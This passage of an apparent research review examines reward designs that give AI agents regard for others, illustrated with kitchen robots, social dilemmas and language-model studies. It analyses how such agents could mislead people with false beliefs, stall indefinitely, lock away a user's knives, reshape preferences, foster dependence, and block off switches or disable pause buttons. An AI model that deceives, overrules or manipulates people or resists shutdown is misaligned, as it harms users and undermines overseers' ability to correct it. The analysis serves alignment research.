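| Wants utensils, will search both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants dishes, will search only one cupboard | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Can't tell that the floor is wet without a sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
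| Would eat expired food if she saw it | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The robot with only the task reward put everything in the corner cupboard, which was quickest for itself. The robot that assumed she could see everything chose the cupboard on the right, which would have been most convenient for somebody who knew where the items were. The third robot put each item back where she expected it and lost four points by doing so. It did this even in the third case, when it wrongly believed she would search both cupboards. It also walked around the wet-floor sign, which the other two knocked over.

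These results show that a robot can take beliefs into account without explicitly modeling them. But the designers wrote the possible human policies by hand, and a real robot would have to know what each person had seen.

The reward also accounts for a person's beliefs only when they affect her return. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly penalize causing a false belief. In the last case, the robot protected the person by keeping her uninformed, closing a cupboard door so that she wouldn't find the expired food. With the same reward, a robot would mislead her whenever a false belief led her to act in a way that increased the reward.

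Measures of power don't avoid this problem. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another when those beliefs would let them achieve more than the truth would. Suppose two students will each wash up only if they expect the other to. A robot could get the kitchen cleaned by falsely telling each that the other has promised to wash up. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot's model predicts. That would discourage the lie, but the robot would need to estimate people's beliefs, which are hard to observe.

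### An agent that never finishes

An agent that expects a bad score for others can avoid it by never finishing. As described earlier, the agent can't gain from this if every step brings a loss and rewards aren't discounted. The full proof also assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that $\alpha_1$ is above zero, and that at least one policy is certain to finish from any starting state.

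Let $c$ and $C$ be the smallest and largest losses that a step can bring, after multiplying by $\alpha_1$. Suppose that a policy has probability $q > 0$ of never finishing. In those runs it loses at least $c$ on every step, so its expected loss after $n$ steps is at least $qcn$, which grows without limit. The score at the end can't make up for this, because it is bounded when there are finitely many value functions and states.

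In a finite world, a policy that is certain to finish has some number of steps $m$ and some probability $p > 0$ such that, wherever the agent is, it finishes within $m$ steps with probability at least $p$. On average, it therefore takes at most $m/p$ steps and loses at most $Cm/p$ plus the worst possible final score. Because this loss is finite, the policy does better than any policy that might go on forever, so the best policy must finish with probability 1.

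Alamdari and colleagues state the result for expected return. The same argument works for worst-case return, the harm-only score and a count of options, which also have a highest and a lowest value. It requires the robot to lose reward on every step. If standing still carried no penalty, a robot facing a score of −20 could stand still for ever and lose nothing.

Discounting also breaks the proof, as in the earlier example at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that loses 1 point per step loses $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ points in total by waiting forever. If the weighted score for others is −20, finishing on the next step loses $1 + 0.9\times 20 = 19$ points, so the robot waits. Each step of delay loses one point but reduces the 20-point loss by a tenth, which saves two points. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the robot keeps waiting.

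It makes no difference how much work remains. If the robot needs $N$ more steps and the weighted score is $-W$, finishing is better when

$$\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^N W \;<\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

and this simplifies to $W < 1/(1-\gamma)$, whatever $N$ is. The limit is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$. All the designs that add a negative score at the end are exposed.

A designer who needs discounting could add a constant to every value function so that no final state has a negative score, but too large a constant makes the robot hurry. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, adding 20 raises a kitchen's score from −20 to 0, and the robot will still take an extra step to save the next student five points. If the designer adds 100 instead, the robot gets 71 by finishing at once and about 67 by taking the extra step first, so it skips the extra step.

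Giving the robot part of the score on every step, as Krakovna and colleagues do for another reason, also removes the incentive to stall. In their formula, each step before the last brings a share $1-\gamma$ of the score. A robot that waited forever in the kitchen worth −20 would lose 3 points per step (1 for the step and 2 as its share of the score), or 30 in total after discounting, while one that finished at once would lose 21. However, the robot again loses reward for the mess it makes halfway through a recipe. A time limit is simpler, but the robot must receive the score when time runs out, or it will wait for the limit.

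### Overruling people for their own good

Suppose a student needs ten steps to make dinner, each scored as −1, and has a one in a hundred chance of cutting herself, which the designer scores as −300. Her expected return is −13. Without knives, she needs twelve steps and is in no danger, so her expected return is −12. If the robot can lock the knives away without lowering its own return, a reward based on her expected return favours doing so at any positive $\alpha_2$, even if she accepts the risk and wants her knives.

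Rewarding the robot for her worst-case return can lead to the same paternalism. The harm-only score avoids this because it doesn't reward the robot for raising her value above −13. Rewarding the number of options she has discourages the robot from locking up the knives, since that would stop her from starting any dish that needs chopping.

Scoring agency can also be paternalistic. A student who hates cooking may want the robot to make dinner every evening for good, and a robot that protects her options would have a reason to refuse. Mitelut and colleagues accept something like this. They argue that people can feel in control when they aren't, so AI systems will increasingly have to judge how an action affects a person's future agency. In a footnote, they even consider it feasible that systems that choose goals for people would be safer than systems that pursue the goals people choose, which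 is an odd conclusion for a defence of human agency. Their practical proposal is more modest. The system would check its actions against agreed rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Giving up cooking wouldn't violate any of these rights, so under this proposal the robot could make the student's dinners.

### Making people easier to satisfy

A robot could also raise a student's score by changing what she wants. If she likes to bake bread, which takes ten steps, and comes to prefer reheated soup, which takes two, her expected return rises from −10 to −2.

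In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, a simulated person chose 10,000 times among four actions with the same average reward. Random outside influences kept changing how much she valued each action, but she still chose all four about equally often. Then a system began to recommend the action it believed she valued most, which also raised the value she placed on that action by 1/200 of the size of the random influence. By the end she was choosing only one action.

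Such small nudges could produce this imbalance because the system kept nudging whichever action was already ahead. Ten thousand random pushes of size 1 mostly cancel out and typically leave a value about 100 away from where it began, while ten thousand nudges of 1/200 in the same direction add up to 50. The result depends on the assumption that the nudges last. If the person's tastes tended to drift back, nudges this small might have no lasting effect.

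A robot's incentive to change what people want depends on when the designer measures those wants. With the fixed value functions of Alamdari and colleagues, the robot gains nothing by making a bread-lover prefer soup, because its score still reflects the kitchen's value to someone who wants bread. If the designer keeps updating the value functions from that person's behaviour or ratings, and training covers a long enough period, the robot can gain by changing that person's preference.

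A robot could inflate a count of options in the same way, by changing the probabilities used in the count. In the earlier example with four equally likely dishes, using the last egg lowered the score to 3/4. If the designer estimated the probabilities from what people try to cook, a robot could raise the score back to 1 without buying eggs by talking everyone out of wanting them. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this incentive by weighting goals equally, but weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it would restore the incentive.

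Freezing the estimates only partly solves the problem. They go out of date when she changes her mind for reasons of her own, and the robot can still influence her even though it gains nothing by doing so. Mitelut and colleagues tested a system that knew the person's initial values and never updated them. This reduced the loss of options but didn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the system could shift the value of any option preserved her choices, though they describe this result as trivial.

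They would also like the system's objective to penalise lost options. Each goal $i$ has a value $f_i$ to the person, which reflects both how good it is for her and how well she can achieve it. If $f_i'$ is its value after an action, the agency term is

$$K' = \sum_i U_i\, f_i' \qquad\text{with}\quad U_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i' \ge f_i \\ w_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is meant to keep a gain in one goal from justifying the loss of another. As written, it doesn't do this when the loss is complete. Suppose bread and omelettes are worth 5 each, and the robot can raise bread to 12 by making omelettes impossible. The term goes from 10 to $12 + w\times 0 = 12$ for any weight $w$, so the robot goes ahead. The weight should apply to the size of the loss. Subtracting the five lost points once more gives $12 - 5 = 7$, which is less than 10, and the robot leaves the omelettes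 alone.

### Dependence and self-protection

A robot that helps people a great deal can make its own reward depend on its continued help. Suppose a robot can either cook for a student every evening or teach her to cook. If it cooks, she can have any of eight dishes, which gives her 3 bits of power, but she forgets how to cook and would have 0 bits without the robot. If it teaches her, she can make four dishes, which gives her 2 bits with or without the robot. With a discount factor of 0.99, her power over all future evenings adds up to 300 bits if the robot cooks and 200 if it teaches, so it chooses to cook.

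Teaching scores higher than cooking if the robot plans for its own possible failure, as Heitzig and Potham propose. They suggest assuming a failure rate above one minus the robot's discount factor, which here means more than 1% per evening. At 2%, the total for cooking falls to about 101, while teaching still brings 200. This calculation leaves out most of their formula, but the full formula should shift the result in the same direction. Expected return needs a similar correction.

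The same usefulness gives the robot a reason to stop people from switching it off. If its cleaning saves each of five students eight steps, switching it off beforehand lowers their combined return by 40 points. When the score adds up their returns, a robot that can block the switch in one step has a reason to do so at any $\alpha_2$ above 1/40. An indifferent robot may also have a reason to block the switch, so that it can finish its task, but concern for others gives it more reason.

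The harm-only score gives the robot less reason to resist being switched off. If harm is measured against the kitchen as the robot found it, a robot that is switched off before it starts has made nobody worse off. It has a reason to stay on only when stopping would leave behind a mess it had made. The penalty in attainable utility preservation more directly discourages the robot from blocking its off switch.

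In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example with pause and destroy buttons, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100, an active pause button adds 1, and the robot keeps that button active if the chance of her pausing it at each step is below about one in eleven. This seems too optimistic. The calculation raises the power figures themselves to an exponent, but by their own definitions power is in bits and should be the exponent. For one person, with their two inequality parameters at 1, the score for each step should be $-2^{-I}$. Her power $I$ is 101 when the robot is working with the button active, 91 when it is paused, and 100 when it has disabled the button. If she pauses it with probability $p$, leaving the button active is better only if

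$$(1-\gamma p)\,2^{-101} + \gamma p\,2^{-91} \;<\; 2^{-100}$$

which requires $\gamma p$ to be below 1/1023. The robot would then disable the button if it expected her to use it more than about once in a thousand steps. With help worth only three bits instead of ten, the limit would be about one in seven.

Heitzig and Potham question whether such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot resists only when resisting increases human power by their measure. But people are most likely to need the button when the measure is wrong, for instance because the robot overrates its own help. In their model, the person presses each button with a fixed probability whatever the robot has been doing, so the robot can't learn anything from her decision to stop it. A robot unsure of its estimates could treat that decision as evidence that it was doing harm.

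Their hedge against failure might help here, because it can also cover the chance that the robot will start working against people. A robot that accounts for this risk should have some reason to leave people a way to stop it, though Heitzig and Potham haven't worked out how large the assumed risk must be for the robot to leave the destroy button active.

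## What happens when the others are learning too?

In most of the experiments so far, only one agent learned, and the others followed fixed policies or moved at random. If the other kitchen users learn too, the robot no longer faces a fixed environment. A policy that worked well last week may work badly this week because the others have adapted to it. They also adapt to the robot's help, as the student did when she left her greasy pan for it to wash.

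### A dilemma for two robots

Suppose two robots share the kitchen, and each can clean up after cooking or leave a mess. If both clean, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cleans, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, where cleaning is "cooperation" and leaving a mess is "defection". A robot that maximises its own payoff leaves a mess whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cleans, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. Two such robots get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both cleaned.

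Now let each robot maximise its own payoff plus $\alpha$ times the other's:

| | The other cleans | The other leaves a mess |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | $3 + 3\alpha$ | $0 + 5\alpha$ |
| Leave a mess | $5 + 0\alpha$ | $1 + \alpha$ |

Against a robot that leaves a mess, cleaning is better when $5\alpha > 1 + \alpha$, so $\alpha$ must be above 1/4. Against a robot that cleans, it is better when $3 + 3\alpha > 5$, so $\alpha$ must be above 2/3. Craft World also had two thresholds, but there the partner followed fixed rules. Here the result depends on both robots' coefficients:

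| First robot's $\alpha$ | Second robot's $\alpha$ | Who cleans | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Neither | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | Only the first | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | One of them | 0 and 5, or 5 and 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | Both | 3 and 3 | 6 |

In the second row, a selfish robot exploits a caring one. The caring robot gets 0, one point less than if it had been selfish too, and its partner gets 5 instead of 1. The partner has no reason to change, because 5 is the highest payoff it can get. Still, the total payoff rises from 2 to 5, so whether this is a bad result depends on whose payoff the designer is responsible for.

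In the third row, the robots care equally, but each prefers to do the opposite of what the other does. If they settle on fixed choices, one of them cleans every evening and gets nothing in return. Two moderately concerned robots can therefore divide the work very unequally.

### How much regard is enough

Apt and Schäfer generalised the upper threshold in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011). They give each player its own payoff plus a fraction $\sigma$ of everybody's total payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest $\sigma$ at which an outcome with the highest possible total is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

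The selfishness level $\sigma$ is what a player would gain by deviating from the best outcome, divided by what the group would lose. In the kitchen, a robot that stops cleaning gains $5 - 3 = 2$ points and the total falls by $6 - 5 = 1$, so $\sigma = 2$. Because the total includes the player's own payoff, the matching caring coefficient is $\sigma/(1+\sigma)$, which is 2/3 as before.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, which is then multiplied by $c$ and divided equally. With $n$ players, the level is

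$$\sigma = \frac{1 - c/n}{c - 1}$$

If the pot doubles and there are five players, $\sigma$ is 0.6 and the caring coefficient must be at least 0.375. With a hundred players, it must be at least about 0.495. If the pot quadruples, five players need a coefficient of about 0.06. The required coefficient is higher when a contribution does less good and when less of it comes back to the contributor.

Apt and Schäfer find that the selfishness level is infinite for some games, including a version of the tragedy of the commons, which means that no caring coefficient below 1 is enough. When players can vary how much they take from a shared resource, taking slightly more than the ideal amount benefits the taker and barely hurts the group as a whole, so anyone who gives others even slightly less weight than themselves will do it.

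### Paying others to care

A caring coefficient changes what a robot maximises but not the payoff it receives, so the exploited robot still gets 0. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) instead have the players sign a binding contract to give each other part of their payoffs. They ask how much of its own payoff each player can keep if cooperation is to be the best choice whatever the others do.

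If each robot keeps a share $s$ of its points and gives the rest to the other, a robot that leaves a mess while its partner cleans ends up with $5s$. If both clean, each ends up with 3, so leaving a mess brings no gain as long as $s$ is at most 3/5. At that limit, the ratio of what they give away to what they keep is again 2/3, but the contract also compensates a robot that cleans alone, which receives 2 of the other's 5 points.

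The transfers can be smaller if each player pays only those whose choices affect it. Willis and colleagues describe a ring of three players in which each can give 3 points to the next one or take 1 point for itself. If each player pays the other two equally, it can keep 3/5 of its payoff. If it pays only the player before it, it can keep 3/4. The difference grows with the size of the ring. With thirty players, each could keep about 9% of its payoff under equal payments, but still 75% under targeted ones.

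The contract needs somebody to enforce it and a reward that can be transferred and that everyone values equally. Two robots with the same owner can exchange points during training, but a student has no use for a robot's reward. Players may also refuse to sign. Willis and colleagues concede that in some games, a player who expects the others to cooperate anyway does better without a contract.

### Why altruists can get stuck

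A selfishness level guarantees only that at least one equilibrium is good. The game may also have bad equilibria, and players' concern for each other can make these more stable. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) studied how the worst stable outcome compares with the best possible outcome as players become more altruistic.

One class of games they studied is cost sharing, in which the users of a facility split its cost equally. Suppose ten students split a monthly fee of 18 for grocery deliveries, and an equally good service charges 1. A selfish student will switch, because her bill falls from 1.80 to 1. The others' bills rise when she leaves, so they switch too, and the ten end up paying 1 in total.

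Now suppose that each student has a caring coefficient of 1/2. The first to switch would save 0.80, but the other nine would have to pay 18 between them instead of 16.20. She counts their extra 1.80 as a loss of 0.90, which is more than she saves, so she stays. Because each student decides alone and reasons the same way, all ten keep paying a total of 18, though they would all switch if they could agree to do it together.

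$n$ students with coefficient $\alpha$ can get stuck with a service that costs up to $n/(1-\alpha)$ times as much as the cheap one. For ten students, this bound is 10 if they are selfish ($\alpha = 0$) and 20 at $\alpha = 1/2$, and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Chen and colleagues prove that the bound is tight when everyone is equally altruistic.

The effect is much smaller in other games. When drivers choose among roads whose delays grow in proportion to traffic, the total delay in the worst stable outcome is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible if everyone is selfish, and 3 times if everyone is fully altruistic. In a simpler version, where each driver picks one road from the same set, altruism lowers the bound for pure Nash equilibria. Chen and colleagues also found that their bounds on the best equilibrium improve with altruism in both the road and cost-sharing games.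 Altruists are less willing to make changes that hurt others, which helps keep both good and bad arrangements stable. These are worst-case bounds, so they don't measure how often learners would reach such outcomes.

### Where one caring agent is enough

In some games, concern for others helps learners reach the better equilibrium. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters get 2 points each if they hunt a stag together, and either can instead get 1 point by gathering mushrooms alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets hurt and loses, say, 2 points. Hunting together and gathering mushrooms are both equilibria, and a hunter who doubts that the other will hunt the stag will gather mushrooms.

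If a selfish hunter thinks the other will hunt with probability $p$, hunting is worth $2p - 2(1-p)$, which is more than the 1 point from staying at home only if $p$ is above 75%. For a hunter who gives both payoffs equal weight, the threshold falls to 37.5%, because if she stays at home, the other may hunt alone and get hurt. She starts hunting sooner than a selfish hunter would. Her partner learns from experience that she turns up, and once his estimate passes 75%, he hunts too. Both then get 2 points, so caring about his payoff has also raised her own.

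In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) prove that when either agent cares more about the other, the pair ends up hunting together from a wider range of starting beliefs. They then trained pairs of agents by policy gradient, which gradually makes rewarded actions more likely, and found that one caring agent was almost as effective as two.

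With five agents, the result depended on who played with whom. When four agents each played only with a fifth, making that central agent a caring one greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. When all five played with one another, a single caring agent made little difference. In another game, everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, and the agents coordinated poorly even when all five cared.

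Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested pairs of agents in small video games. In one, a plant was worth 1 point to whoever picked it young and 2 points to both players if they let it ripen. Having one caring agent helped, because agents that moved at random often came across ripe plants and learned the value of waiting. But it helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt, where the stag chased the nearest player. The two agents rarely reached the stag together by chance, so even the caring agent learned to avoid it.

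A caring agent gains in a stag hunt because its partner's best reply to cooperation is to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, the best reply is to defect, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a caring agent may be exploited there. They add that an agent should play selfishly even in a stag hunt if its partner doesn't adapt enough to learn to hunt.

### Guilt and envy

A different kind of auxiliary reward can turn the first game into the second. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes:

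$$U_i = r_i - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward and $N$ is the number of agents. The weight $a$ applies when others are ahead, and $b$ applies when the agent is ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare these to envy and guilt, respectively.

In the kitchen dilemma, if its partner cleans, a robot with $b = 1/2$ gets 3 by cleaning and $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$ by leaving a mess. If its partner leaves a mess, the robot gets at most 0 by cleaning and 1 by leaving a mess. The robot therefore cleans only if it expects its partner to clean, as in a stag hunt. A selfish partner can't exploit this robot for long, but could always exploit one with $\alpha = 1$.

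Hughes and colleagues tested these rewards in two video games in which five agents each got a point for every apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and they don't grow back at all in an area that has been stripped. In both games, an agent could fine another agent 50 points but would lose 1 point itself. Agents with only the task reward failed to find good outcomes in either game.

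Guilt worked in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples. Envy didn't help there, because fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent was enough to stop the others from taking too much. It fined them, and the group lost huge amounts of reward to the fines.

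When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared in both games. They conclude that the signal works partly because it penalises greedy behaviour long before the apples run out.

Guilty agents were less robust in Cleanup than the two-robot example suggests. Hughes and colleagues call them "quite exploitable", because guilt worked only when a large part of the group had it. This is probably partly because clean water grows apples for everybody, so an agent can't clean only for those who clean in return.

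Adding envy to stop free-riding also gives agents a reason to make others worse off. In a separate test, an agent with few apples could press a button that removed all the remaining apples from a richer agent's room. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples.

The agents in these experiments could observe a running total of everyone's rewards, whereas those in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, described earlier, had to estimate it.

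### Aiming for a share

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether all the agents in a group should have the same degree of concern. They used social value orientation, a psychological measure of how a person prefers to divide benefits with others. Each agent has a target angle $\theta^*$, and its reward is

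$$U_i = r_i - w\,\Big|\,\theta^* - \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\Big|$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others and $w$ is a weight. An agent with a target of 45° wants to get as much as the others do on average. At 90°, it wants them to get everything.

This differs from a caring coefficient because the angle depends on proportions, not amounts. If an agent with a target of 90° has no apples, the penalty is zero whether the others have one apple each or a hundred. The extra term therefore gives the agent a reason to go without apples, but no direct reason to make the others better off.

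McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest in which a patch of apples never regrows once it is empty. In some populations all agents had the same target angle, and in others the angles were spread around an average. The equality scores in the table run from 0, where one agent got everything, to 1, where everyone got the same.

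| Target angles | HarvestPatch: total return | Equality | Cleanup: total return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists did much better in total than the selfish agents but divided the apples very unequally. Nearly all of them tried to go without, and a few specialised in collecting what the rest left. Identical agents also ended up in unequal roles in the third row of the two-robot table. Mixed populations with an average of 75° divided the apples much more equally, and their total in Cleanup was more than three times as high.

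McKee and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity. In HarvestPatch, the median return, a measure of how a typical agent did, was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 and 4.2. But the uniform populations had angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, and none had 75°, the average at which mixed populations did best. At 45°, the only average both kinds shared, the returns were similar. The gain may therefore come largely from high but incomplete altruism, and testing this would require a uniform population at 75°. Three years later, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) still described the link between diverse preferences and diverse behaviour as under-explored.

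### Staying responsive to a partner

Agents that learn together can also come to rely too heavily on one another's habits. If a robot has learned that its partner always turns left at the stove, it may stop looking and then collide with the partner when the partner changes route. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) tries to prevent this with an auxiliary reward based on empowerment.

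One version, transfer empowerment, measures how much one agent's action could influence another agent's next action, in bits. An agent that ignores its partner scores zero, so the reward encourages it to stay responsive to its partner. Because the measure is of potential influence, the partner doesn't have to keep varying its behaviour. A second version, joint empowerment, measures how much all the agents' actions together determine the next state, and takes less computation than transfer empowerment in large groups.

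In one test, a speaker used five symbols to guide a listener to one of six landmarks, past obstacles that only the speaker could see. With transfer empowerment, the listener reached the target in 61% of episodes, compared with 41% for a standard method of training agents together. In an easier version with three landmarks and no obstacles, both methods succeeded about 92% of the time. When three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, joint empowerment raised the success rate from 81% to 96%. It also cut the collision rate from 12.7% to 5.6% for three simulated cars at road junctions.

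All of these agents shared a single reward, so none could gain at another's expense. The experiments therefore show that responsiveness helps a team, but not what happens when a partner has interests of its own. In the kitchen dilemma, a robot that reacts reliably to its partner could reciprocate when the partner cleans, or it could be easy to exploit. Empowerment is equally high in both cases. Van der Heiden and colleagues rely on the task reward to select good reactions, and they leave unfamiliar partners to future work.

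### Should regard depend on how others behave?

The best-known strategy that rewards cooperation is tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did last time. Suppose the two robots meet every evening, with a 90% chance each time that there will be another meeting. Against tit for tat, a selfish robot's best policy is to always clean, which earns it an expected total of 30 points. If it never cleans, it gets 5 on the first evening and 1 on each later one, for an expected total of 14. If it alternates, its expected total is about 26.

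Cleaning remains best for the selfish robot as long as the chance of another evening is at least 2/3, which is also the upper threshold for $\alpha$. The two thresholds match because a selfish robot that leaves a mess once and then goes back to cleaning gets 0 on the following evening, the same as its partner got the evening before. Tit for tat therefore makes a selfish robot act as if it cared about its partner, with a coefficient equal to the chance that they will meet again.

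Tit for tat also limits the damage from a partner that never cleans. It loses one point on the first evening and then gets 1 point per evening, like a selfish robot, while a robot with $\alpha = 1$ gets 0 every evening. But if one of two tit-for-tat robots fails to clean by accident, they take turns leaving a mess and average 2.5 points instead of 3 until there is another accident. Willis and colleagues add that shirking can be hard to detect. Reciprocity also breaks down if both sides know which evening is the last, since neither has a reason to clean on that evening, and therefore none on the evening before, and so on back to the first.

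A designer could build this into the reward by setting $\alpha$ to 1 for a partner that cleaned last time and to 0 for one that did not. This makes sense between robots with different owners, because otherwise the caring robot's owner is worse off when the other robot free-rides. Peysakhovich and Lerer likewise recommend considering conditionally cooperative strategies when a partner might exploit the agent.

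The argument is weaker when the others are people. A robot that cleans for a student who never cleans loses some points in a training program. That loss matters only if the robot's owner needed the time or the student would otherwise have cleaned. The student may also have a good reason, such as a broken wrist. And many of the people the robot affects cannot return a favour, including visitors who come once and bystanders who never meet it.

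A designer could make favours conditional while keeping a fixed weight on avoiding harm. The robot might stop washing the pans of a student who never washes up, but it would still disinfect the counter after cooking with peanuts if she were allergic to them. To distinguish withholding a favour from doing harm, the designer again needs a reference state. A robot that doesn't clean is withholding a favour if the kitchen is normally dirty, but doing harm if the kitchen is normally clean.

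## Has concern for others been trained into language models?

In most of the experiments described so far, a designer wrote concern for others into a formula and a small program learned from it. Language models acquire their behaviour less directly. A developer trains a model to predict the text in a vast collection, then fine-tunes it by training it further on selected examples or with a reward. When such a model acts considerately, there is usually no caring coefficient to look up.

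A language model's considerate behaviour could have several sources. The developer may have rewarded the model for serving other people's interests. Someone may have penalised harm to them, perhaps only by adding a line to the model's instructions. Or the model may have picked up considerate habits from its training text or from training with some other aim, in which case researchers can observe the behaviour but can't find its cause in a reward formula.

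### What users' approval leaves out

Fine-tuning has traditionally relied on people's ratings of a model's answers. The developer trains a preference model to predict which answers people will like and uses its predictions as the reward. The assistant is therefore already rewarded for its effect on someone else, but only for how much the user likes the answer at the time.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They count a user as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. They could seldom see what users did afterwards, so they mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, which they found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.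 Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In one pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them, and users appeared to send them word for word.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Training on approval could therefore reward an assistant for eroding its users' agency, much as Mitelut and colleagues feared. However, Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer.

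Their definition doesn't count every loss of ability as disempowerment. Someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered, because she can still see her situation accurately and act on her values. The student who forgot how to cook while a robot brought her dinner might not be disempowered either, even though the number of dishes she could start by herself fell to zero.

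*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models with 3,000 simulated requests. It scored six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Another language model graded each answer by deducting points from ten. For example, an assistant lost seven points if it gave the complete solution to a statistics student who had asked only for guidance.

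Support for agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models scored highest on average but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. In that category, the simulated user holds an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and the assistant loses points for steering her towards a conventional benefit such as money, though some users would welcome the reminder. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage maximising the benchmark score. It would make a poor reward by itself because, for example, an experienced user who knows her request is ambiguous may prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question.

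### Writing only what is predictable

Ellis and colleagues used a method called Empower to train a coding assistant without any ratings. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants, and she then has to repair it. Empower teaches the assistant to write the predictable part of a program and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

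The training data are existing programs. The method picks a random point in a program and uses a language model to calculate how likely the following text is. Let $\ell_{1:n}$ be the first $n$ tokens, which are words or parts of words, and let $\hat\pi$ be the probability that the model gives to a continuation. The assistant then learns to write the next $i^*$ tokens, where

$$i^* = \max\big\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\,\big\}$$

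This is the longest continuation whose probability as a whole is above $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The first four together have a probability of 0.83, and all five have 0.33. At $\eta = 0.32$ the cut-off is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. At $\eta = 4$ the cut-off is 1/16, and the assistant would write all five.

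The connection with empowerment is an inequality. Ellis and colleagues use effective empowerment, the version without the maximum, which here is the information that the programmer's next token $\ell^H_{n+1}$ gives about the later text $\ell^+$. A token can't give more information than its own uncertainty:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\,\ell^+\mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\approx\; -\log \hat\pi(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n})$$

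A predictable token therefore gives the person who types it little influence, and she loses little if the assistant types it for her. But an unpredictable token may not matter either. A variable's name, for example, is hard to guess and recurs throughout a program, so it counts as an important choice by this measure, like the light switches in the kitchen. The method is a rule for choosing training examples rather than an auxiliary reward, and it never calculates whether the programmer ends up with more influence.

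In a simulated test on 554 programming problems, another language model played the programmer. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens. The programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with an assistant fine-tuned on continuations chosen without the probability rule. The same model that played the programmer had written the training programs, so a test with people was important.

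In that test, 18 people each worked for 15 minutes with an Empower assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained assistant that could suggest at most 20 tokens. They did not know which was which. When asked which they would rather use, 78% chose Empower.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
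| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

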